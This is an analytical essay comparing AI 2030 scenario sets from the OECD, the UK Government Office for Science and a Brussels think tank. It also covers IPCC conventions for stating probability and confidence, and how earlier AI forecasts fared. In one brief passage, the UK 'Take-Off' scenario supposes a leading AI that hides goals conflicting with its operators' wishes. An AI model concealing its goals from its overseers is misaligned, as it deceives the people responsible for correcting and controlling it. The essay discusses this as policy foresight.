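Scenario writers can describe several futures without claiming to know which one will happen, so they are well placed to compare how AI would develop with and without a particular policy. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a set of scenarios in July 2025. Hobbs and colleagues wrote another for the OECD in February 2026, and the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published a third in June 2026. The sets differ mainly in what they allow to vary, which affects how much influence people appear to have over AI.

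### How the OECD built its scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues began with published research, using information available up to October 2025. They then interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They asked the specialists what the best AI systems would and would not do reliably in 2030, how much human help the systems would need, and what evidence supported their expectations. A larger OECD group of experts reviewed the draft. The result is a working paper, so it doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

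The team also used foresight methods, such as horizon scanning (looking for early signs of change) and driver mapping (listing the forces that could speed up or slow down a trend). These methods helped them identify the questions that AI in 2030 seems to depend on. Will larger training runs keep producing better models? Will the reasoning that models learn from mathematics and coding carry over to other work? Will AI systems be able to keep learning after release? Will they speed up AI research?

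The evidence on the last question conflicted. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers completed 26% more tasks when they had AI assistants. In another trial, experienced programmers worked about 20% more slowly with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools tested are now out of date, but these trials were part of the best evidence available when the team wrote the scenarios.

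To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues projected time horizons for seven kinds of task. In software engineering, they started from tasks of 137 minutes at 50% success and a doubling time of seven months. They then made a different assumption for each scenario:

- **Progress stalls:** the time horizon doubles once more and then stops growing.
- **Progress slows:** each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so the first three take 7, 9.1 and 11.8 months.
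- **Progress continues:** every doubling takes seven months.
- **Progress accelerates:** each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first three take 7, 6.3 and 5.7 months.

These small differences add up over the roughly 56 months from October 2025 to mid-2030. At the steady rate, that is enough time for eight doublings, which would turn 137 minutes into about 585 hours. The slowing scenario allows between four and five doublings. The accelerating one allows 15, which would produce a time horizon of about 75,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work. Hobbs and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond one month, because they think the measure stops being useful there.

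They also acknowledge that the 10% figure is fairly arbitrary. Nobody has measured this number, and the date when AI would reach the level of the accelerating scenario depends heavily on it. That date would be 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and 2034 if each were only 3% faster.

The time units can also mislead. Hobbs and colleagues define a month as 43,830 minutes, which includes nights and weekends, so their results list the 585 hours as 24 days. A person working eight hours a day would need 73 working days, or about three and a half months. Their description of the same scenario mentions tasks that take a person roughly a month, which looks consistent with 24 days but is less than a third of the projected working time.

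Finally, the team scored each scenario on the OECD's nine AI capability indicators. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly equal to human ability. In late 2024 the best systems scored 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and memory. They scored 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (checking one's own reasoning), physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

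The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and the team did not calculate them from the time horizons. If progress slows, for example, the projection has AI solving mathematics problems that would take a person 17 days of continuous work. Yet the score for problem solving rises only from 2 to 3, probably because the indicator covers much more than mathematics.

### Four scenarios and eight variants

The days and months in this table are the OECD's round-the-clock ones.

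| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Length of software task | Main pathway | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress stalls** | Much the same as in 2025: short, clearly defined tasks, with people providing context and checking the results | 4 hours | Current methods reach a hard limit and nobody finds a major new one | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960 |
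| **Progress slows** | Assist with tasks that take a person hours or days, but struggle to learn new skills after release | 2 days | The easy discoveries run out and larger models bring smaller gains | Antibiotics, which scientists discovered quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and more slowly afterwards |
| **Progress continues** | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with people setting the goals and limits | 24 days | Larger training runs or new ideas keep paying off | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years for five decades |
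| **Progress accelerates** | Match or surpass people at most or all mental work, and guide robots through complex jobs in many industries | Over a month | Larger training runs, new breakthroughs and AI's own contributions to AI research reinforce one another | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 as new methods appeared |

If progress stalls, all nine scores stay the same. If it slows, language reaches 4, while social interaction, problem solving and metacognition reach 3. If it continues, six scores reach 4, and social interaction and the two robotics scores reach 3. If it accelerates, the two robotics scores reach 4 and the rest reach 5.

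The four main scenarios assume that AI's strengths and weaknesses stay roughly in their present proportions. This may be wrong, so the team added two variants of each scenario:

- **Progress stalls:** AI becomes a *narrow tool* that gets better at specific problems such as coding, or systems become *simple agents* that can monitor their own work on routine computer tasks.
- **Progress slows:** *simple robots* learn to cope with clutter and changing light, or AI remains *socially limited* and handles groups of people badly.
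- **Progress continues:** *forgetful AI* reasons well but can't reliably learn anything new after training, or *digital-only AI* excels on a computer and makes little progress in the physical world.
- **Progress accelerates:** robotics catches up, producing *artificial general intelligence* that scores 5 on everything, or mental abilities pass the top of the scale and produce *superintelligence*.

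Variants of a scenario can matter as much as the overall pace of progress. Digital-only AI could transform accountancy but leave most construction work unchanged, so a government that planned only for "continued progress" might retrain the wrong people.

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to discount any of the scenarios or variants, and they assigned no probabilities. A scenario they didn't discount could therefore have a 2% chance or a 60% chance. When asked what they expected in 2030, the experts they interviewed described AI that fitted the slowing or continuing scenario, but they all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought even superintelligence was possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people within decades.

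### Where policy enters the OECD scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues include government policy among the possible causes of each scenario, whether it "deliberately or unintentionally" stalls, slows, supports or speeds up AI development. They also note that governments influence developers' access to energy and water. Researchers estimated in 2024 that one training run in 2030 might need 6 gigawatts of power, compared with about 20 gigawatts for all American data centres at the time. In Chile, Google stopped work on a data centre because of concerns about its water use.

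But none of the scenarios follows a policy from its adoption to its effect. They describe what might arrive and recommend that governments prepare for all of it, so AI capability looks like something outside governments' control. A stall caused by an international treaty gets the same scores as one caused by a technical limit, even though countries could cancel the treaty, while the technical limit would remain until somebody found a way around it.

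The comparison with aircraft has the same weakness. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the plateau in speed to the sound barrier and the rapid increase in drag, but the American ban on supersonic flights over land also made faster aircraft less attractive to airlines.

In a clearer example of choice, the experts the OECD interviewed said that the amount of human involvement an AI system needs is partly a design decision and could vary greatly between futures. One company could therefore build a product that asks for approval before each important step, while another with an equally capable model builds one that doesn't, and capability scores would not show the difference.

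### The UK's five scenarios

GO-Science built its scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a lot for AI's future and are hard to predict. It scored each from 1 to 5, and a high score isn't always good. A 5 for labour displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers. A 5 for security means that systems do what their operators intend and that misuse causes less harm, and a high score for distribution means that many companies and countries can build leading systems.

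| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The five scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks. In *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, it matches most people at most of them, and in *Take-Off* it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. None of the GO-Science scenarios is equivalent to the OECD's stall, because even a capability score of 1 means AI is substantially better than it was in 2026. By February 2026, according to GO-Science, the best systems could already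 complete 12-hour software tasks at 50% success, three times as long as the tasks in the OECD's stalled scenario for 2030.

The scenarios *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* show why it helps to separate what AI can do from the effects it has. In both, AI can automate most tasks that a person could do remotely. In *Augmented Growth*, laws, social expectations and practical limits keep people involved in most work. Companies use AI mainly to produce more, unemployment stays stable and the economy booms. In *Transformation Economy*, companies automate whole jobs, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit goes to two American companies.

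Choices about AI cause part of this difference. In *Augmented Growth*, allied countries agree on safety standards after dangerous incidents, and organisations limit what AI agents may do without approval. But a shortage of computing power, which nobody directly chose, also slows automation in that scenario. GO-Science wrote these outcomes into the stories rather than deriving them from evidence about particular laws. The two scenarios therefore show that equally capable AI could plausibly lead to very different economies, but not how much any policy would contribute.

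In *Take-Off*, the UK scenario with the most capable AI, the United States and China race, and the leading AI hides goals that conflict with its operators' wishes. The UK set has no contrasting scenario in which equally capable AI arrives under better conditions. GO-Science acknowledges in its analysis that very capable AI could encourage countries to cooperate as well as to race, but someone who read only the stories might think that superhuman AI and an arms race necessarily come together.

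In the UK scenarios, AI capability also depends partly on human decisions. In *Slow Burn*, progress slows because of limits on compute, data and current model designs. In *Open Frontier*, geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Both scenarios have the same capability score, but diplomats could help ease the conflict in *Open Frontier*.

GO-Science left any new UK government action out of its scenarios so that officials could add a policy and consider what would change. Other governments can still act. In *Take-Off*, for example, the United States merges its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership and controls access to their best systems.

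### What changed from the first UK set

GO-Science prepared its first set of scenarios in a hurry in 2023 for the Bletchley summit. It consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team removed those that didn't make sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

The 2026 team kept most of that framework but separated labour displacement from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The scenarios changed more. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) left out any largely favourable future because its purpose was to give policymakers problems to solve. GO-Science has since added *Augmented Growth* to balance the risks with opportunities. "AI Disappoints" became *Slow Burn* because the team no longer thought AI was likely to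 be a clear disappointment. The team also merged two scenarios about extremely capable AI into *Take-Off*.

The scores from the two sets can't be compared directly because the scale is relative to current systems and recent progress. GO-Science lowered the capability score of the scenario now called *Open Frontier* from 3 to 1, but this doesn't mean it expects weaker AI, because faster progress between 2023 and 2026 raised the level that counts as a slowdown.

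### A treaty as one of the variables

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Another covers a major policy, namely whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, agree to binding limits on developing the most powerful models. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

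*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) turns this work into five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. Each has more than one ending. In *The Plateau*, progress slows until a leading company attempts one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run achieves little, investors lose interest and cheap AI gradually becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival publishes the weights of a similar model. Hackers remove that model's safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small businesses and local governments.

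The branching format makes it easy to see when a decision matters. In the second ending, the rival company could have kept its model private, and governments could have restricted its release. But the endings first diverge because a training run fails in one and succeeds in the other, so they differ because of both luck in research and decisions about what to do with the result.

The team also discarded combinations in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought those combinations unlikely. This makes sense for an exercise in finding problems, but it means that the share of scenarios in which something goes badly wrong cannot be used to estimate how likely that is.

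### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Climate scientists had a similar argument in 2001. The year before, the IPCC had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, which six modelling teams had developed from four basic stories. The IPCC called them all "equally valid" and assigned no probabilities.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) summarised his concern that if experts don't provide probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably invent their own, without the methods experts use to control common biases.

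Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, disagreed. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they argued that researchers should study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. In their view, the kind of probabilities used for natural events doesn't suit human choices. A hydrologist can estimate the chance of a flood from records of past floods, but the 21st century will happen only once, and people may change their behaviour after reading a forecast. The IPCC scenario report also warned that nobody can measure the uncertainty from factors researchers don't know about.

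As Schneider predicted, within months climate modellers who needed probabilities treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weights would produce strange results for the UK's AI scenarios. Two of the five scenarios in the first set had the maximum capability score, so extremely capable AI would get a 40% chance. After GO-Science merged those two, the chance would fall to 20%, even though AI had advanced rapidly in the meantime.

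Users can also weight scenarios without using numbers. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed highly capable AI as a baseline and used only the three scenarios that contain it. It chose them because they were useful for testing its policies, not because it had calculated that they were likelier, but the effect on that exercise was the same as giving a slowdown zero probability.

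The scenario writers have views about likelihood too. GO-Science says that estimating each scenario's likelihood is outside the scope of its work, but it expects the market for the most advanced AI to "remain highly concentrated" towards 2030. It therefore presumably considers *Open Frontier*, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, less likely than some of the other scenarios. The OECD's experts leaned towards the two middle scenarios. Readers who have to piece such judgments together from scattered remarks could easily get them wrong.

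On AI capability, Schneider has the stronger argument. Researchers will be able to check whether AI can complete a particular kind of task by 2030, so they can score the forecasts and learn whose to trust. Forecasters already give probabilities for outcomes much like the OECD's scenarios, as economists and AI experts did for three levels of progress in the study by Karger and colleagues. Nine interviews would be a weak basis for precise probabilities, but the OECD could have asked a larger group and published the full spread of answers.

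Grübler and Nakićenović's objection is stronger when applied to superintelligence. Nobody has seen a comparable event, so a forecaster's record on benchmarks may be a poor guide to their judgment about superintelligence. Informed people could still use a probability to express how seriously they take the possibility, as long as readers don't mistake it for a measured frequency.

Their objection also applies to the human decisions that affect capability. Suppose AI progress has a 5% chance of stalling by 2030 if governments don't restrict it and a 50% chance if they agree on strict limits. If the chance of such an agreement is 20%, the overall chance of a stall is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. A company deciding whether to build a chip factory can use the 14%, but a government deciding whether to support the agreement needs the 5% and the 50%, because the difference between them estimates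 how much the agreement would raise the chance of a stall.

For AI policy, Grübler and Nakićenović are right about a government's own decisions. If forecasters gave the United States a 10% chance of limiting large training runs, the president could not use that number to decide whether to limit them. A president who treated the low number as a reason not to try would also help make the forecast come true.

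But they go too far if they mean that nobody can usefully assign probabilities to human choices. People forecast elections and wars, and British ministers need some idea of what the American and Chinese governments will do. GO-Science roughly follows this distinction by leaving out only British policy. It could also have estimated how likely other countries are to cooperate, while still leaving Britain's response open.

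The OECD would find this harder because its members include both the United States and countries like Portugal, which have little influence over the leading AI companies and must treat American decisions as outside events. The OECD could serve both by publishing two probabilities for each scenario, one assuming that governments limit the most powerful AI and one assuming that they don't. Portugal could combine them with its own estimate of what the United States will do, and American officials could compare them before deciding whether to set limits.

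## Stating confidence in words: climate reports and AI reports compared

Scientists who decline to give a probability still have to choose words such as "likely" or "plausible", and readers then supply their own numbers. The IPCC has had rules for these words since 2000, and psychologists have tested how well readers understand them. The AI reports use many of the same words without tying them to probabilities.

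### Confidence and likelihood

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave climate scientists two scales. One of them, confidence, describes how well supported a finding is. Scientists rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability, so a statistician can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

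Likelihood is a probability expressed in words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". A likelihood term normally implies high confidence, and authors add the confidence level if it is lower. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they are supposed to report that and use neither scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know the odds, which is different from having good reason to think the odds are even.

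The note also warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. It suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

The IPCC's findings about sea level, from the assessment it completed in 2023, show how the two scales work together. The IPCC considered it virtually certain that the sea would keep rising this century. If greenhouse gas emissions are very high, it projected that the rise by 2100 is "likely" to be between 63 and 101 centimetres, which means at least a 66% chance. It labelled this range as having only medium confidence.

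The scientists knew least about how quickly the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might break up. With very high emissions, a rapid break-up could bring sea level rise close to two metres. The scientists had low confidence in this projection but considered it too serious to omit. The IPCC shows it as a separate dashed line in the graph *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900*.

The scientists made a separate projection for each emissions path. With low emissions, the likely rise is 32 to 62 centimetres. Comparing the paths shows how much difference people's choices could make, while the width of each range shows how much scientists don't know.

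### What happens when governments approve the wording

Scientists write the IPCC's long chapters, and governments accept these without editing them. Far more people read the short summary for policymakers, which governments must approve by consensus, sentence by sentence. Delegates from up to 195 countries meet the lead authors for several days to go through the draft. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters, but they cannot refuse a deletion that only makes the summary less informative.

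In 1995 the draft said the evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. After objections from oil-exporting countries, the delegates settled on "discernible". In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia objected to the words "very high confidence" in a statement that warming was already affecting many natural systems, and the final version gave no confidence level. In 2014 delegates removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary, but they stayed in the full report.

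Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response* argues that government approval makes the reports cautious because governments prefer the status quo. The consensus rule also encourages caution because a single reluctant government can delay a strongly worded sentence. But some governments, such as those of low-lying islands, push for stronger wording, and the scientists present limit how far any government can shift it. Approval also makes it harder for a government to dismiss findings that its own delegates accepted.

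Governments negotiated the resolution that created the UN's AI panel. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes those negotiations, led by Costa Rica and Spain, as arduous. If governments also had to approve the text of the AI reports, the United States and China would both have to accept any sentence about whether governments could slow AI down, and each might read it as an argument for restricting its own companies.

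### How readers understand the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. They gave the probability they thought each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest it could be. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a range of numbers beside each term.

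A later study tested eight sentences in 24 countries and 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the results for each term. In this table, the columns for terms shown without numbers include people who could look up the definitions.

| Term | What the IPCC means | Typical American answer, no numbers in the sentence | Typical American answer, numbers in the sentence | Answers worldwide that fit the IPCC's range, no numbers | Answers worldwide that fit, with numbers |
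|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

Readers took the more extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the definitions specify. Their interpretations also varied widely, which the medians don't show. After reading that the late 20th century was "very likely" the warmest 50-year period in the northern hemisphere for 500 years, a quarter of the American volunteers took this to mean a probability below 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Among those who could consult it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who couldn't.

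The results for the negative terms may exaggerate the problem. To get enough examples, the researchers rewrote some of the IPCC's sentences, and three of the six containing "unlikely" or "very unlikely" had a second negative, as in "It is very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue to become more frequent". Some volunteers may have lost track of the meaning. That can't explain the answers for "very likely", which appeared in straightforward sentences.

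Printing the numbers in the sentence improved understanding in every country, but most answers were still wrong. Budescu told SciDev.Net reporters Verma, Howgego and Padma that people may have let their own views of climate change affect their answers. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, told them he saw no reason for change because officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. But people who misread "very likely" as 70% have no reason to object, because they don't know they have misread it.

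Budescu recommends that authors always give numbers with the words, stop the categories from overlapping, and move the boundaries closer to ordinary usage. He also wants authors to narrow a range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)". The Illinois experiment supports narrowing the range. When the sentence gave a narrower range for "very likely", the gap between a typical volunteer's lowest and highest values fell from 23 percentage points to 11. A drawback of moving the boundaries is that "very likely" would no longer mean what it did in earlier reports.

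The pull towards 50% makes a rare disaster seem more likely. If an AI report described a takeover by 2030 as "very unlikely", meaning a 1% chance, some readers might assume the chance was 20% or 30%. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports a different problem with such terms, based on eight experiments with 4,150 participants. People thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when they read that it was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". Experts who all believe that a disaster has a 5% chance would therefore do better to write "a 5% chance" than "unlikely".

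### Do scientific panels understate dangers?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that the IPCC, which climate sceptics have often accused of exaggerating, had more often understated climate change, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models the IPCC used in 2007. None of the IPCC's projections had included the effects of carbon released by thawing permafrost, which holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

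Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Scientists may also fear public attacks. Herrando-Pérez (2019) also blames the IPCC's rules, arguing that its openness about uncertainty makes its reporting conservative.

The record is more mixed than the theory suggests. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated warming and that its later temperature projections were about right. Their strongest example, sea level, also looks weaker over a longer period. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison of the IPCC's mid-1990s projections with three decades of satellite measurements. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the IPCC had projected a rise of 8 centimetres and the sea rose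 by 9. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that regional projections were too high in some places and too low in others.

Scientists have erred more consistently on processes they couldn't model. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, plus an unspecified amount from the ice sheets. A hurried reader would remember 59 centimetres as the worst case, although that figure left out the part that worried the scientists most. The dashed line in the later graph is a better solution.

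AI research has a similar problem with the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. But some of the evidence comes from companies that want investment and so have reasons to make AI sound more powerful than it is. The two pressures might cancel out, or either might dominate, so we can't assume that AI reports also understate.

### One sentence about AI

In the executive summary of the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write of the years to 2030 that "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically.

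As a forecast, the sentence rules out almost nothing, because AI would have to get worse to clearly contradict it. It is more informative as a description of the evidence, since it implies that nobody is justified in being certain of either a plateau or an explosion in capabilities. That would be useful to a minister who had heard from only one side.

However, "plausible" has no agreed meaning. A finance official might take the sentence to mean that progress will probably continue, with about a 2% chance of dramatic acceleration. A security official might see three possibilities and give each about a one-in-three chance. Both readings fit the sentence, but if an emergency plan isn't worth its cost unless the chance of acceleration exceeds 5%, only the security official will pay for it.

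The word "accelerate" is also vague. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining an event precisely before giving its probability, since otherwise people may disagree about the event while thinking they disagree about the odds. An AI report could define acceleration as a time horizon that doubles in less than half the time it takes now.

Elsewhere in their report, Bengio and colleagues give two of the missing numbers. They come from METR's pilot study of whether AI progress could become three times as fast. With those numbers and the IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement, the sentence could read:

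> Between now and 2030, AI progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate (limited evidence, low agreement). In a small 2025 study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

Both officials now have the same figures. They may still disagree with the forecasters, but they would have to explain why. A better version would also give the spread of answers within each group.

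The rewritten sentence still gives no probability for a slowdown, because Bengio and colleagues cite none. Economists in the study by Karger and colleagues gave its "slow" scenario an average probability of 39%, but that scenario describes fairly capable AI rather than a plateau, so the 39% can't serve as the missing probability.

Bengio and colleagues also use "likely" for claims that differ greatly in probability. They write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", a forecast some economists would qualify. They also write that safety measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is practically certain, since incidents already happen. Under the IPCC's rules, they could have stated the second claim as a fact.

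### The case against copying the IPCC

Climate scientists have a well-tested theory of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and they can run a climate model many times to see how the results vary. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate what future AI systems will be able to do. If an AI report used a term such as "very likely", readers could think a guess was as well founded as a climate projection.

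This is a good reason to avoid likelihood terms for most statements about AI in 2030, but the IPCC's rules already discourage them when evidence is poor. The same rules allow probabilities based on experts' judgment as long as authors explain the basis for those probabilities. AI reports could reasonably copy the ratings for evidence and agreement, which require no theory, and attribute any probability to the people who gave it.

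The speed of AI development causes another difficulty. The IPCC takes five to seven years over each full assessment, and a finding about sea level rarely changes much in that time. The Safety Report covers research published before December 2025, and some of its figures were out of date within months. A government might keep relying on a probability after the evidence behind it had changed. Vague wording goes out of date too, but readers are less likely to notice. They can compare a dated number with what happened next, and the Safety Report could revise it in its short updates between editions.

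The most serious objection is that opinion about AI is split into camps. In the *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* project, the worried participants put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The average is about 10%, which is far from both groups' estimates. The IPCC's terms would also hide the split. The worried group's figure counts as "unlikely", the sceptics' counts as "exceptionally unlikely", and the average falls on the edge of "very unlikely".

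Mastrandrea and colleagues partly anticipated this. They ask authors to decide early which questions need a single collective judgment and which need a description of several views. For catastrophic risk from AI, the second approach is clearly better. A report could state that one group of experts puts the risk near 20% and another well below 1%, then explain what each group expects to happen. Readers would learn more from this than from the 10% or the words "experts disagree", which could equally describe a split between 4% and 6%.

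### Proposals for the AI reports

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper written before the UN panel existed, discusses how to organise scientific advice on AI. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, the paper recommends dividing the work. The UN would bring governments together to build consensus on the broad questions AI raises, even if this took longer. Another organisation would use academic experts to assess extreme risks, publish more often and pass its findings to the UN.

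The Safety Report and the UN panel now divide the subjects between them roughly this way, but the panel has neither the slow pace nor the government consensus that the Carnegie paper described.

Dividing the work this way would make it easier to use numbers where they help most. If governments had to negotiate a probability of losing control of AI, they would probably choose a figure for political reasons or produce none. A smaller group of scientists could publish a range without anyone's permission. If both bodies used the same definitions, officials could also tell whether "likely" meant the same thing in both reports, which they can't do now.

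The UN panel could start by following the IPCC's advice to write down individual estimates before a discussion. Its 40 members could each answer the same ten or so precisely defined questions about AI in 2030, first on their own and again after debating the evidence. If the panel published both sets of answers without names, readers could see whether the answers fell into one group or several, and whether the debate had changed anyone's mind. Members would not have to agree on a number, and repeating the questions every year would show how their views changed as new evidence came in.

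## How earlier forecasts and scenarios have held up

Many AI forecasts that gave a number and a date can now be checked against what happened. In the table below, "too slow" means progress came sooner than forecast, and "too fast" means it came later.

The Olympiad forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The prediction about scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic fields, came from its makers. The forecasts of programming scores and revenue come from a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares those forecasts with the results. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged a time-horizon forecast too low seven weeks after making it.

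| Statement | Made in | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a 2.3% chance (superforecasters) or an 8.6% chance (experts) of Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI could plausibly exceed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | 45% in about May 2026 | Too fast by at least four months |
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, will be 88% at the end of 2025 | Early 2025 | 81% | Too fast by 7 points |
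| Combined revenue of the leading AI companies in 2025 | Early 2025 | About twice the forecast | Too slow by a factor of two |
| AI has a 50% chance of reaching 55% on FrontierMath by 2027, and 75% by 2030 | 2025 | 88% in 2026 | Too slow by about four years for the 2030 score |
| AI has a 10% chance of solving, or greatly helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2027 | 2025 | Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Too slow |
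| AI will solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Too slow by about five years |
| Time horizons double every seven months, which implies 3.4 hours in February 2026 | October 2025 | About 12 hours | Too slow by a factor of 3.5 |
| The longest time horizon at the end of 2026 will be 24 hours | January 2026 | 12 hours by February, and Cotra now guesses over 100 by the end of the year | Probably too slow by a factor of four |

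The two FrontierMath figures may not cover the same problems. Bengio and colleagues cite a forecast about undergraduate-level problems, while the United Nations panel's 88% includes much harder ones. The forecast underestimated progress either way. If the forecasters meant only the easiest problems, the comparable score is probably above 88%, because models do better on easier problems.

The table makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. Events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too slow, but not that it was too fast, which can't be known until 2030 is over. The forecasts for 2025 are a fairer test because their dates have passed. Two of them were too slow (the Olympiad and revenue) and two were too fast (Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified). The Forecasting Research Institute adds three forecasts from the 2022 tournament, in which both experts and superforecasters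 underestimated progress on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Forecasters have therefore been too slow more often than too fast, but much less consistently than the table suggests.

### The time-horizon trend

The Safety Report's seven-month doubling time for time horizons was a reasonable average for the previous six years, but it was already out of date as a forecast. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Doubling every seven months multiplies time horizons by 3.3 a year, and doubling every four months multiplies them by 8. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that they were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

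The growth rate of AI time horizons is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test included only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

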